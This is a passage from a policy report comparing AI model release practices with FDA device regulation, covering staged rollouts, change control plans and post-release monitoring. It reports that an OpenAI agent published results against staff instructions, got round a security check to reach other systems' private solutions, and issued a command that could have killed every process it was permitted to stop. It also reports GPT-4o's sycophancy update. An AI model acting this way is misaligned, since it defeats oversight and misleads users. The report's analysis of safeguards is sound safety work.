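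In the quoted passage, Amodei does not explain how Anthropic will measure that improvement, so when releases resume, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the classifiers met the standard or the company relaxed it. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to an employee's. That could help them check, but it does not in itself let them stop a release.

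The commercial cost of stopping is also uncertain. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described the pause as the company's first major public decision about a model since its shares began trading earlier that month. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of what a long pause would cost, particularly if competitors kept releasing models.

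Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Anthropic was willing to hold a model back in November, and proposals for government approval of models would require developers to do so.

### OpenAI's long-running model

The model whose problems OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 could work by itself for very long periods. It had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI first allowed limited use inside the company and monitored what the model did.

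OpenAI described two failures in some detail. In one, staff had told the model to post the results of an experiment only on an internal channel. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for a public submission. The model followed those instead, got past restrictions on outside access and published the results. In the other, it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to a problem. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it found a way round the check, stating in its reasoning that this was its aim.

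Earlier models had usually stopped when they met such restrictions. OpenAI had designed its existing tests for shorter tasks, which is partly why they missed the new behaviour. Many of its safeguards also checked only one action at a time, but a series of acceptable-looking steps can lead to something no one would approve.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the public submission, but other people working on the benchmark had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The result was harmless and perhaps useful to them, but it shows that limiting who can use an agent does not necessarily limit whom it affects. If the model had published a customer's data, withdrawing the submission would not have made the data private again.

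After pausing access, OpenAI created new tests based on the failures. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the new model to retain them. It also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session so the user can decide whether to continue. Users could also see more clearly what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited internal access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

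The replay is reasonable evidence that OpenAI had improved its defences against the failures it knew about. It is weaker evidence about new failures, because the tasks came from the same period of use that had supplied the new tests. A fresh set of long tasks would have been a harder test. OpenAI also acknowledged that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, since the model's actions vary and the reconstructed setting is imperfect.

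A device reviewer might also question how OpenAI rated severity. In one "low-severity" case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out before it ran. A risk file would include what the command could have done on a machine running something important, as well as what actually happened.

Outsiders can see the public submission and the entries that cite it. Nearly everything else comes only from OpenAI, including the decision to pause, the results of the replay and the lack of serious problems afterwards. The company did not publish how many people used the model, how many failures it found, how many tasks it replayed or what share of bad actions the monitor caught. It also did not report any criteria set in advance for restoring access. It may have had some, but a reader cannot tell whether the model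 passed a fixed test or the people who wanted to use it decided the results looked good enough.

### The FDA's TEMPO pilot

The FDA has also begun testing early release. Its Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes pilot, or TEMPO, lets selected companies offer digital devices to some patients before the agency has authorized the devices for that use. The pilot relies on enforcement discretion, meaning the FDA chooses not to enforce certain requirements in stated circumstances. The FDA announced the pilot in December 2025 and said the design should suit the "rapid and iterative nature of digital health development".

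Companies can use this exemption only within ACCESS, a Medicare payment scheme for chronic disease that began in July 2026. ACCESS pays care organizations according to whether their patients' health improves. A manufacturer can be one of those organizations, and it then earns more if it reports good outcomes. This makes it especially important to settle the method of analysis before the results arrive.

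The eligibility rules limit how much harm the pilot could do. According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a company needs a finished device that supports clinician-supervised outpatient treatment and has no potential for serious risk to patients. The device must address a listed condition, such as diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic muscle or joint pain, depression or anxiety. The manufacturer needs a US legal entity and must keep its device records at a registered US site, which makes inspection easier. The agency plans to accept about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

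Diabetes is on the list, but the hypothetical assistant would probably not qualify, because no clinician supervises its users and a wrong insulin dose can kill.

The FDA asks promising applicants for evidence that the device is adequately safe, works as designed and has a reasonable prospect of helping patients. It also suggests that they send:

- a plan for reducing risks and for collecting, monitoring and reporting data from use
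- performance goals for patient outcomes, with a statistical plan for analysing them
- a schedule of interim reports, for example every six months, covering adverse events, new risks and progress
- a timetable for collecting the data and applying for authorization, for instance through a 510(k).

The agency calls these types of information helpful, so they are less binding than the rules for a normal application. But it expects participants to eventually apply for authorization using the data from the pilot. A performance goal might be a certain average fall in HbA1c, a measure of blood glucose over several months, among patients who use the device for half a year. If the manufacturer writes down the goal in advance, it cannot later choose whichever measure happened to improve.

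By late August, the FDA had accepted four companies. The descriptions in the table come from *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health). The last column also draws on *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (Innolitics), which contradicts the Becker's article on one product.

| Company | Product and purpose | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | The Glucose Health Program combines glucose readings with AI insights, to help screen for diabetes and improve glucose control | Yes, according to Innolitics |
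| Cadence | HypertensionOS helps clinicians adjust medication for adults with stage 2 high blood pressure | Yes, according to Becker's Behavioral Health; Innolitics calls it "algorithm-driven" |
| Limbic | Unpacked, a voice agent, delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety | Yes, according to both |
| SonderMind | A phone app supports adults with moderate depression or anxiety alongside therapy or medication | Neither describes it as generative |

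Acceptance into the pilot does not authorize a product, so the FDA could accept these products even though a government spokesperson said in September that the agency had not yet authorized any generative AI-enabled device. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for their intended uses in the pilot.

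The products also differ in how many chances there are to catch a mistake. HypertensionOS proposes a change in treatment and a clinician decides whether to make it, as Innolitics' *Cadence Enters TEMPO* explains. Unpacked talks directly to the patient, so a harmful reply could reach them before a clinician sees it. However, Limbic has published seven peer-reviewed papers, while the other three companies have published little about the studies behind their products, according to Innolitics.

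TEMPO's rules are clearer about how a device enters the pilot than about how it leaves. Before applications opened, the law firm Hogan Lovells pointed out that the FDA had not said how long a device could stay, how the agency would remove one, or what would happen if the data were negative or inconclusive. In *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*, the firm also asked whether companies could run one trial after another. Without answers, a device that neither clearly helps nor clearly harms could stay in use for a long time.

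During its internal release, OpenAI could detect a failure and cut off access quickly, but no outside body had agreed beforehand on what would count as success. TEMPO gives the FDA a set of goals and a right to expect results, but a report every six months is too slow to catch a fault that appears in one software update. A manufacturer would still need to monitor its software between reports and have the authority to stop the release.

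### What a 1% stage can reveal

The developer of the hypothetical assistant could combine the two approaches by writing a stopping rule and then releasing a new version to a random 1% of users. If these users asked 10,000 insulin-dose questions a week, about 10 answers would be wrong at the old error rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 20 would be wrong if the new version doubled that rate.

A week with 14 errors could occur at either the old rate or the doubled rate, so the developer has to choose a number of errors at which it will stop. The next table shows some possible rules, assuming that errors occur independently and that the developer finds all of them.

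| Length of stage | Average errors at the old rate | Average errors at the doubled rate | Stop at | Chance of stopping at the old rate | Chance of stopping at the doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4 errors | 6% | 32% |
| 1 week | 10 | 20 | 16 errors | 5% | 84% |
| 2 weeks | 20 | 40 | 29 errors | 3% | 97% |

One day is too short to detect the change, but after two weeks the developer would very probably detect it. Most of these errors would not injure anyone. Under the risk file's invented figures, there is one serious harm for every 200 wrong answers, so a week at the doubled rate would cause an average of 0.1 serious harms in the 1% group. If every user had received the new version, the average would be 10.

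With the same figures, the 1% group would suffer only about one serious injury every ten weeks even at the doubled rate, so the developer cannot wait for injuries to reveal a problem. Wrong answers would reveal it much sooner, but only if somebody recognizes them as wrong.

If the developer relies on complaints and users report one in ten wrong answers, it would expect one report a week at the old error rate and two at the doubled rate. The chance of getting exactly one report in a week would be 37% at the old rate and 27% at the doubled rate, so the developer could learn almost nothing from a single complaint. Users may also never learn that an answer was wrong. Someone who takes slightly too little insulin for a month may blame the effects on their diet. Even a user who ends up in hospital may not tell the developer.

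An error that no one notices can still harm the user, but the developer learns nothing from it and may take the lack of complaints as a reason to widen the release. To avoid this, the developer would have to look for errors itself. At two minutes each, grading all 10,000 answers would take clinicians about 333 hours a week, the work of more than eight full-time people. A large company could do this, though it would be expensive. Automatic grading would cost less, but the developer would first need to measure how many known errors the grader misses.

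Rare faults are harder to find. Suppose the new version introduces a dangerous error that occurs once in 100,000 questions. A week at the 1% stage would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one example. For a 95% chance of seeing the error, the developer would need about 300,000 questions, which would take 30 weeks at 1% of users, three weeks at 10%, and about two days at full release. Each wider stage can therefore reveal faults that the previous one was too small to detect, so the developer should keep grading answers as the release expands.

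The choice of users also matters. Employees and enthusiasts are convenient, but few of them may take insulin, and those who do may write clearer questions than most patients would. Choosing users at random avoids this problem and allows a direct comparison with people still using the old version in the same week. If a holiday brought harder questions about food and alcohol, both groups would ask them.

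The developer could also begin with a shadow deployment, running the new version on 10,000 real questions so that clinicians could count its errors at no risk to the people asking. A live stage would still be useful, because the shadow test would not show whether users follow the new answers without checking them, or what they ask next. But skipping the shadow test exposes users to a risk the developer could have avoided.

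### Consent

A staged release puts the early risk on a small group, and later users benefit from what the developer learns. People in the first group have a strong claim to be told about the risk and to refuse it.

TEMPO addresses this in part. Care organizations in ACCESS must obtain "enhanced consent", which tells patients that the device is in an FDA pilot and that the FDA will receive certain data, according to Hogan Lovells. But manufacturers can also ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and on institutional review boards, the committees that approve and oversee research on people. The FDA decides these requests device by device. If it agreed to both, patients would know that they were in a pilot but might lack the independent ethical review of an ordinary trial. They would also need to be told plainly that the FDA has not evaluated whether the device works, because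 those two disclosures do not make that clear.

MedTech Dive reported that patient groups have called for broader oversight of generative AI in mental health. Their concern applies quite strongly to Unpacked, because its users have significant depression or anxiety and may find it hard to judge whether the therapy is going wrong.

For the hypothetical assistant, a line in the terms of service would be a poor way to get consent, since few people would read it before asking about a dose. The developer could instead show a short notice with the first insulin question, explaining that the new version is being tested, that its doses may be wrong and that the user can keep the old version. Some people would decline, and those who agreed might be younger or more confident than those who didn't. To keep the comparison fair, the developer could ask for consent first and then randomly assign the volunteers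 to the old or new version. The results would still apply most directly to people like the volunteers.

Consent does not make a badly designed stage acceptable. A user can agree to a small, explained risk, but cannot check whether the developer is grading the answers or will stop at 16 errors. A rollback protects later users, but not someone who has already injected the wrong dose.

Users' consent also does not cover other people. People who saw the OpenAI model's public submission had not agreed to take part in its internal trial, and Hugging Face had not agreed to the breach of its systems. Because a developer cannot ask everyone an agent might affect, it has to contain the actions of any agent that can act outside the company and set a stopping rule before the first stage.

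## Controlling changes after release

After a version passes every stage of its release, its developer will still fix faults, add features and retrain the model, and any of these changes can invalidate earlier test results. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) reports that the agency analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of those 242 (79%), the maker had introduced the defect while changing the software after its initial production and distribution.

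The data are more than 25 years old, and they don't show how risky an average change was, because the FDA did not report how many changes caused no trouble. But even perfect testing before the first sale would have prevented only about one in five of those software recalls. The FDA explained that a small change in one place can have a large effect elsewhere in a program. It therefore expects makers to work out how much of the program each change affects and then run regression tests, which check that the parts nobody meant to change still work.

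### When a change needs a new submission

The maker of a 510(k)-cleared device needs a new clearance before it sells a version with a major change to the intended use, or with any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker makes the first judgement itself and keeps its reasons on file, where an FDA investigator can ask for them. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) breaks the decision into four main questions:

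1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the maker probably does not need a new 510(k).
2. Does it only return the software to the specification that the FDA cleared? Again, the maker probably does not need one.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, or does it add or alter a control that prevents serious harm? If so, the maker probably needs a new 510(k).
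4. Could it significantly affect the device's clinical function or performance? If so, the maker probably needs one.

If none of these questions leads to a submission, the maker records its analysis and makes the change. For an insulin calculator, correcting a rounding error that broke the written specification would normally need only a note on file. Raising the largest permitted dose adjustment from 20% to 30% would loosen a control against serious harm, so it would probably need a new clearance.

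The FDA gives a similar example about a surgical robot that stops when its sensors disagree. The manufacturer widens the permitted movement to reduce false alarms. Although its own analysis shows that the wider limit is still safe, the manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) because the limit protects patients from serious harm. A change meant to make the device significantly safer also counts as a significant change and requires a new submission.

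When the maker changes the software, it compares the new version with the one the FDA last cleared, even if it has released many versions since. Otherwise, a series of small changes, each harmless by itself, could add up to a different product that nobody outside the company had reviewed. The FDA treats every software modification as a design change, whether the maker calls it a patch, a hot fix or a tweak. By that standard, adding one sentence to a model's system prompt would be a design change.

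### Predetermined change control plans

Requiring a new submission for every significant change would be slow for software that improves every few weeks. Congress created the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in 2022 partly to deal with this. The maker describes future changes in its marketing submission, and if the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without submitting again. The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), came out in August 2025 and has the same three parts. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) explains those parts in detail, based on the December version.

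In the first part of the plan, the maker describes each modification in enough detail for someone to test it and specifies the performance the device must achieve afterwards. The maker also states whether the change will happen automatically or manually, when it will happen, and how many of the devices in use will receive it. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes.

In the modification protocol, the maker explains how it will develop, test and introduce each change. This includes where the training and test data will come from, what would trigger retraining, which acceptance criteria the new version must meet, and how users will learn about the update. The test data should be independent of the training data and come from several sites. A traceability table links each change to the relevant parts of the protocol.

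The maker also commits to recording any test failure it cannot resolve and to leaving out the change that caused it. It can retest after fixing the problem or finding that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Allowing retests is reasonable, but a maker that wants to release an update has an incentive to attribute a failure to the test.

The last part is the impact assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, including the risk of unintended bias. Because two changes can pass their own tests and still cause harm together, the maker also considers how the changes affect one another and what happens if it makes them all.

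A PCCP normally cannot extend the intended use, although the FDA allows for certain changes to the patients or conditions the device is for. UpDoc, for example, could not use one to let its software choose treatments without a doctor's plan. A maker that later wants to make a change the plan doesn't cover has to get a revised plan authorized first. If it departs from the plan without authorization, the FDA may treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and can seek to seize it or stop its sale. The August guidance includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

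The FDA may also refuse to clear a device with a PCCP if the manufacturer has a record of breaking the quality rules. This record matters because the agency approves the method in advance and relies on the company to follow it, without seeing the test results before each update.

### UpDoc's plan

The FDA authorized a PCCP for UpDoc when it cleared the insulin app. In its decision summary, the FDA refers to six categories of modification but lists only five, which appear in the table. The faults in the last column are illustrative.

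| Category | Examples from the plan | A fault the tests should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | The target range for fasting glucose, the highest dose a doctor can set, the symptoms that count as hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose) | A shorter symptom list fails to lock dosing for a patient who needs help |
| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins, dosing ranges from updated guidelines | The software confuses two insulins with similar names |
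| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting, corrections before meals, sliding scales | A correction ignores insulin that the patient has just taken |
| User interface | Spanish and Mandarin versions, new layouts and colours | A translation confuses "before meals" with "after meals" |
| Data input | Apple HealthKit, new glucose monitors, external logs | A reading arrives in the wrong unit |

UpDoc has to run automated tests on individual units of code, on the connections between them and on existing functions, and the software must pass every test. Imported data must match manually entered values exactly, with no errors in unit conversion. Clinical experts review the changes, and UpDoc tests them with users if the risk is high enough. The company then informs patients and clinicians of the changes through summaries in the app and the clinicians' portal, updated instructions, and training for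 clinicians when it adds a feature.

Every modification must also keep the dose calculation deterministic and leave "core clinical decision-making" unchanged. It is not obvious how UpDoc could add carbohydrate counting under that condition, because this would calculate doses in a new way. A doctor would probably still set the rule and the software would only carry it out, but this is not clear from the FDA's summary.

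A 100% pass rate is a sensible rule for deterministic code but a poor one for a language model. Suppose a model makes one error in every 1,000 answers. It has a 90% chance of answering 100 test questions without an error, but only a 37% chance of answering 1,000 without one. If every answer had to be right, a company would therefore be more likely to pass with a smaller, less informative test.

None of the listed categories covers replacing the language model that patients talk to. To switch models, UpDoc would have to work through the FDA's four questions. A new model that recorded the wrong glucose reading could contribute to serious harm, so UpDoc would need to either show that its existing dosing limits controlled that risk or submit again.

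### The sycophancy update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how a change can pass a lab's tests and still make the product worse. GPT-4o was then a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2 May 2025) reports that it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI recognized that this could be a safety problem for people who had mental health difficulties or relied on the model emotionally.

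OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year. For each one, it tested many small adjustments separately, combined them and retrained the model. Part of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals can reward correct answers, safe behaviour or answers users like, and the balance between them shapes the model's behaviour.

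For the April update, OpenAI combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. The model's memory of earlier conversations also made it worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

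OpenAI then checked the new version in several ways. Offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared questions without users, generally looked good. So did A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI called "vibe checks". Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody specifically flagged sycophancy.

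OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide and health. It measured hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, not to decide whether to launch.

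OpenAI therefore had to weigh good results against the testers' unease. It released the update because the people who had tried it liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The longer account added that the changes had interacted and that testers had had doubts.

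OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them perfectly and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and user tests, check more carefully whether models followed its Model Spec, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. It had not announced the April update prominently because it expected a subtle change, and its release notes had too little detail. It said it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

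### Which device control would have helped

Traceability is the device control most likely to have caught the fault. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the company had something close to a written requirement. A table linking each requirement to a test would have shown that this one had no test. Someone would still have had to design a good one, but the team would have known before launch that it had no direct evidence about sycophancy.

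A device team might also have questioned the A/B test, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then judged it partly by them. If flattery raises ratings, the training makes the model more flattering, and this appears as an improvement in the test. To validate the change, OpenAI needed a measure that users' immediate approval could not distort, such as whether the model corrected a user's mistaken belief.

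The FDA's third question would also have been useful. OpenAI says the primary reward signal worked as a control on sycophancy and that the update weakened this control. If the company had recorded the control in a risk file, the new reward signal should have triggered a closer review. But the team would have needed to know that the primary signal limited sycophancy, and OpenAI may have understood this only afterwards.

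Device design reviews would have been less certain to help. Reviewers would have had to record the testers' concerns and the company's response, but they could still have decided that good test results outweighed a vague unease. OpenAI's promise to block launches on such evidence could be stronger, but it has no rule for how much unease is enough, so its value depends on who decides and how badly that person wants to launch.

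The volunteer stage has a similar weakness, because volunteers may enjoy flattery as much as the people in the A/B test did. Two days of wide use revealed what OpenAI's tests had missed, but flattery is unusually easy for users to notice. An update that made insulin doses slightly too high could stay in use much longer before anyone noticed.

### Faults outside the model

Anthropic had a different kind of failure in August and early September 2025, when users complained that its Claude models were giving worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that the company traced the complaints to three separate faults in the systems that run the models. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced on 12 September that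 it had found and dealt with each cause, and closed the incident five days later.

Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip, each needing its own optimizations. Its evaluations missed the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company's further explanation that its privacy controls had kept engineers from seeing many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults.

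OpenAI trained its model towards the wrong behaviour, but Anthropic's problem was in the system that delivered the model's answers, so even a perfect review of the model would have missed it. The relevant device control is the transfer step, in which the maker confirms that customers receive the product that passed the tests. The FDA also warns that changes to compilers, drivers, software libraries or hardware platforms can have unexpected effects on a device, even if the maker did not mean to change what the device does.

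Anthropic could have sent identical questions to each platform and compared the responses directly, which can reveal a fault even when most final answers are still correct. Running its existing evaluations on every type of chip might not have been enough, since those evaluations had missed the decline. A device maker that found such a fault could usually fix it without a new 510(k), because the fix would return the product to its cleared specification.

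InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a similar problem involving three overlapping changes to Anthropic's coding tool, none of which affected the model's weights. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to make Claude less wordy. Together with other changes to the instructions, it made the tool worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it four days later. Anthropic wrote that the complaints had been hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that at first neither staff use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. This supports the FDA's practice of treating every change, however small, as a design change and assessing changes together as well as separately.

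### A change plan for the assistant

The developer of the hypothetical assistant could write its own change plan for insulin questions. The FDA authorizes PCCPs only for devices, so this would be an internal document with no legal protection. In this example, the assistant already uses the controls from the risk file, including a fixed calculator and a block on doses above the doctor's maximum. All the figures are invented.

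| Planned change | Test | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Add a newly approved insulin to the calculator | Automated tests of all dose rules, old and new | The calculator passes every test |
| Reword the model's standing instructions | 18,500 insulin questions to each version | The developer can rule out a rise of 1 wrong answer per 1,000, with 95% confidence |
| Retrain the model | The same comparison, tests for flattery and needless refusals, then two weeks with 1% of users | The new version meets the same limit, passes the other tests and makes fewer than 29 errors in the 1% stage |
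| Move the model to different chips | Identical questions on the old and new chips | The answers differ no more than they do between repeated runs on the old chips |

Some changes would fall outside the plan, such as giving doses without a maximum set by a doctor, answering questions about children's doses or controlling an insulin pump. The developer would have to revisit the intended use and the risk file before making any of these. For changes within the plan, it would assess how each one interacts with the others, answer testers' objections in writing, tell users what had changed and keep the previous version ready to restore. Someone outside the product team would need the authority to reject an update.

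The number of questions comes from a standard comparison of two error rates. If the old version's rate is *p*₁ and the developer wants to detect a rise to *p*₂, the number of questions for each version is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The constant *z*₁ is 1.645, which gives an unchanged version a 5% chance of failing by bad luck. The other constant, *z*₂, is 0.842, which gives the developer an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. To detect a rise from 1 to 2 errors per 1,000, the developer needs about 18,500 questions per version. On average, the old version would make about 19 errors and the new one 37. With 19 errors from the old version, the developer would conclude that the new one was worse if it made 31 or more.

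In the staged release, 10,000 questions gave a similar chance of detecting a doubled error rate, but that calculation treated the old rate as known. Measuring both rates takes more questions because random variation affects both results. At two minutes per answer, clinicians would need over 1,200 hours to grade all 37,000 answers. The developer could reduce this work by asking both versions the same questions, if the two tend to fail on the same ones.

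An 80% chance of detection still lets one in five such updates through. The plan in the table therefore requires evidence that any rise in the error rate is small. The new version passes only if the upper end of the uncertainty range for the rise is below 1 error per 1,000. With 18,500 questions per version, an update that doubled the error rate would pass about 5% of the time, and an update that left it unchanged would pass about 92% of the time. This rule also removes the incentive to run a small test, because the uncertainty range would be wide and the update would fail.

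Smaller increases take many more questions to detect. The same formula gives about 62,000 questions per version for a rise from 1 to 1.5 errors per 1,000, and about 1.3 million for a rise from 1 to 1.1. Few developers could check every update for a 10% increase, but eight such increases in a row would more than double the error rate, even though each version would probably have looked acceptable when compared with the previous one. The developer can guard against this by following the FDA's rule and also comparing each new version with the original.

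### Why retraining resists a list of changes

The calculator's row in the table works like an ordinary PCCP because engineers can say in advance what they will change and what should stay the same. The FDA notes that a change is less likely to have unintended effects if the software consists of clearly separated modules. A language model isn't separated this way, so training it to give better answers about insulin adjusts many of the parameters it also uses to write poems, interpret unclear messages and decide when to disagree with a user.

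A single listed item, "Retrain the model", can therefore cover many possible changes in behaviour. OpenAI could have written a short, accurate list of the changes in its April update (user feedback, memory and fresher data) and still omitted the effect that mattered. Hall Render likewise notes that, in PCCPs for generative AI, makers may struggle to specify in advance what an update to a model, its instructions or its information sources will do.

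The FDA has not decided how to control changes to generative AI devices after release. Its August 2026 discussion paper considered controls ranging from documenting a change internally to getting the agency's permission first, with predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) as one mechanism, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One idea is to use premarket test results as a baseline and repeat the tests after every change. The maker would then promise a level of performance instead of a list of effects. Innolitics compares a PCCP to "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved".

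This is probably the most practical approach for a retrained model, but it protects users only from faults that someone has thought to test for. If OpenAI had repeated its existing tests after the April update, it would have approved the update again. The maker would also need to keep some questions secret, replace others regularly and add new kinds of test after each failure.

Performance can also get worse without an update. Doctors may adopt a new insulin that is missing from the model's training data, or users may start asking harder questions. Lenz points out that under the QMSR, a design change triggers verification after release, so slow drift might not. A change plan for a language model should therefore include tests at fixed intervals, even when the developer has changed nothing.

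When conventional software calculates the dose, as in UpDoc, a developer needs to know less about a retrained model. The hypothetical assistant's developer could then focus its tests on whether the model records facts correctly, prompts the user for missing ones and passes on the calculator's answer unchanged.

### Building on another company's model

These controls assume that the company making the change also tests it. Suppose instead that a separate device maker builds a regulated insulin app on the hypothetical assistant's model. One of the lab's many updates, made for programmers, could also change how the app responds to patients. The device maker would then have to show that its app was still safe.

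IEC 62304 calls software of this kind "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers software that was not developed for the device or that lacks adequate development records. Device makers have long used such software, including operating systems and databases. The FDA holds them responsible for making sure it works in their product, and expects them to assess the supplier's work and fill the gaps with their own. They should also know exactly which version they are using.

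Changes to a language model are harder to control than changes to a database, because the model's useful behaviour is open-ended, while the device maker can often specify what a database should return. The model may also run on the supplier's servers, so the supplier can change it without the device maker installing anything. According to Covington, the FDA has asked which contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers manage such updates.

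Hall Render suggests that companies look at version control, notice of updates, rights to audit the supplier, service commitments, help with incidents and plans for losing access. A good contract for the insulin app might fix the model version, require several months' notice of any change and give the app's maker early access to test the replacement. It would have to cover infrastructure and instructions as well as the model's weights, because Anthropic's users received worse answers when infrastructure was faulty and when instructions were altered.

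The device maker should also check that the supplier keeps its promise. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch a supplier that had changed its model without notice. Such a test could quickly reveal a new style of answer or a large fall in accuracy, but would take longer to reveal small changes. With 1,000 new questions a night, the maker would need more than a week to detect an increase from 1 to 2 errors per 1,000, even if it knew the old rate exactly.

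A fixed version solves the problem only while the supplier keeps it available. Labs eventually retire old models, since running them takes computing power that newer ones could use. Suppose a lab gives six months' notice, and the device maker needs three months to adapt and test its app and another four to obtain a new clearance. Patients would be without the app for a month, or the maker would have to use a model it had not finished checking. The maker should therefore agree with the lab on a retirement date before building the product, and begin testing a replacement well before that date.

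The maker could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own servers, where no supplier can withdraw it. The maker would then have full control over the version, but would also have to operate the model securely and fix its faults. An old model may also have a known weakness that the lab has corrected in later versions, so the maker has to weigh the risk of changing models against the risk of keeping the old one.

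Even with a good contract, the device maker may not learn how the lab trained the model or where it tends to fail. To address this, the FDA has proposed a voluntary master file for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The lab would send confidential information directly to the agency, and device makers could refer to it in their submissions with the lab's permission. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), a partner at the law firm compared the idea to an arrangement for drugs. A gel capsule maker may not want to reveal the capsule's ingredients to a drug company, but the FDA needs to know them to assess the drug.

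The file could include the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, test results for different patient groups, its safeguards, and a commitment to notify device makers of updates. Several device makers could rely on one file instead of each trying to obtain the same information. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to prove that its product was safe.

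Getting labs to take part would be difficult. A lab would have to prepare the file, keep it current and trust the FDA with trade secrets, while device makers would receive most of the benefit. Medical customers may also bring in too little revenue to justify the work. According to Innolitics, the FDA acknowledged that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asked what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks a lab could use such a file to attract medical customers. That could work if device makers refused to build on models without a file, but they have little bargaining power when only a few labs offer the models they want.

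The commitment on updates would probably be the most valuable part of the file for device makers and the hardest for a lab to accept. Details of architecture and training data help a reviewer understand one version, but they go out of date when the lab replaces that version. A promise to give six months' notice, or to keep an old version running, would protect patients through the next change. It would also limit how quickly the lab could withdraw or correct a model, and that speed is one of the main advantages the lab expects from iterative deployment. A workable promise would need an exception for urgent safety fixes, with immediate notice to every device maker that uses the model.

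## Monitoring, reporting and correcting failures

A developer must learn of a fault before it can correct it or restore an earlier version. Device makers learn of faults largely from complaints, and US rules specify how they must handle each one. A lab that runs its model on its own servers could learn much more, because every conversation passes through them. Some laws now require labs to report certain serious incidents, but for most failures the lab decides what to look for and whom to tell.

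### From a complaint to a recall

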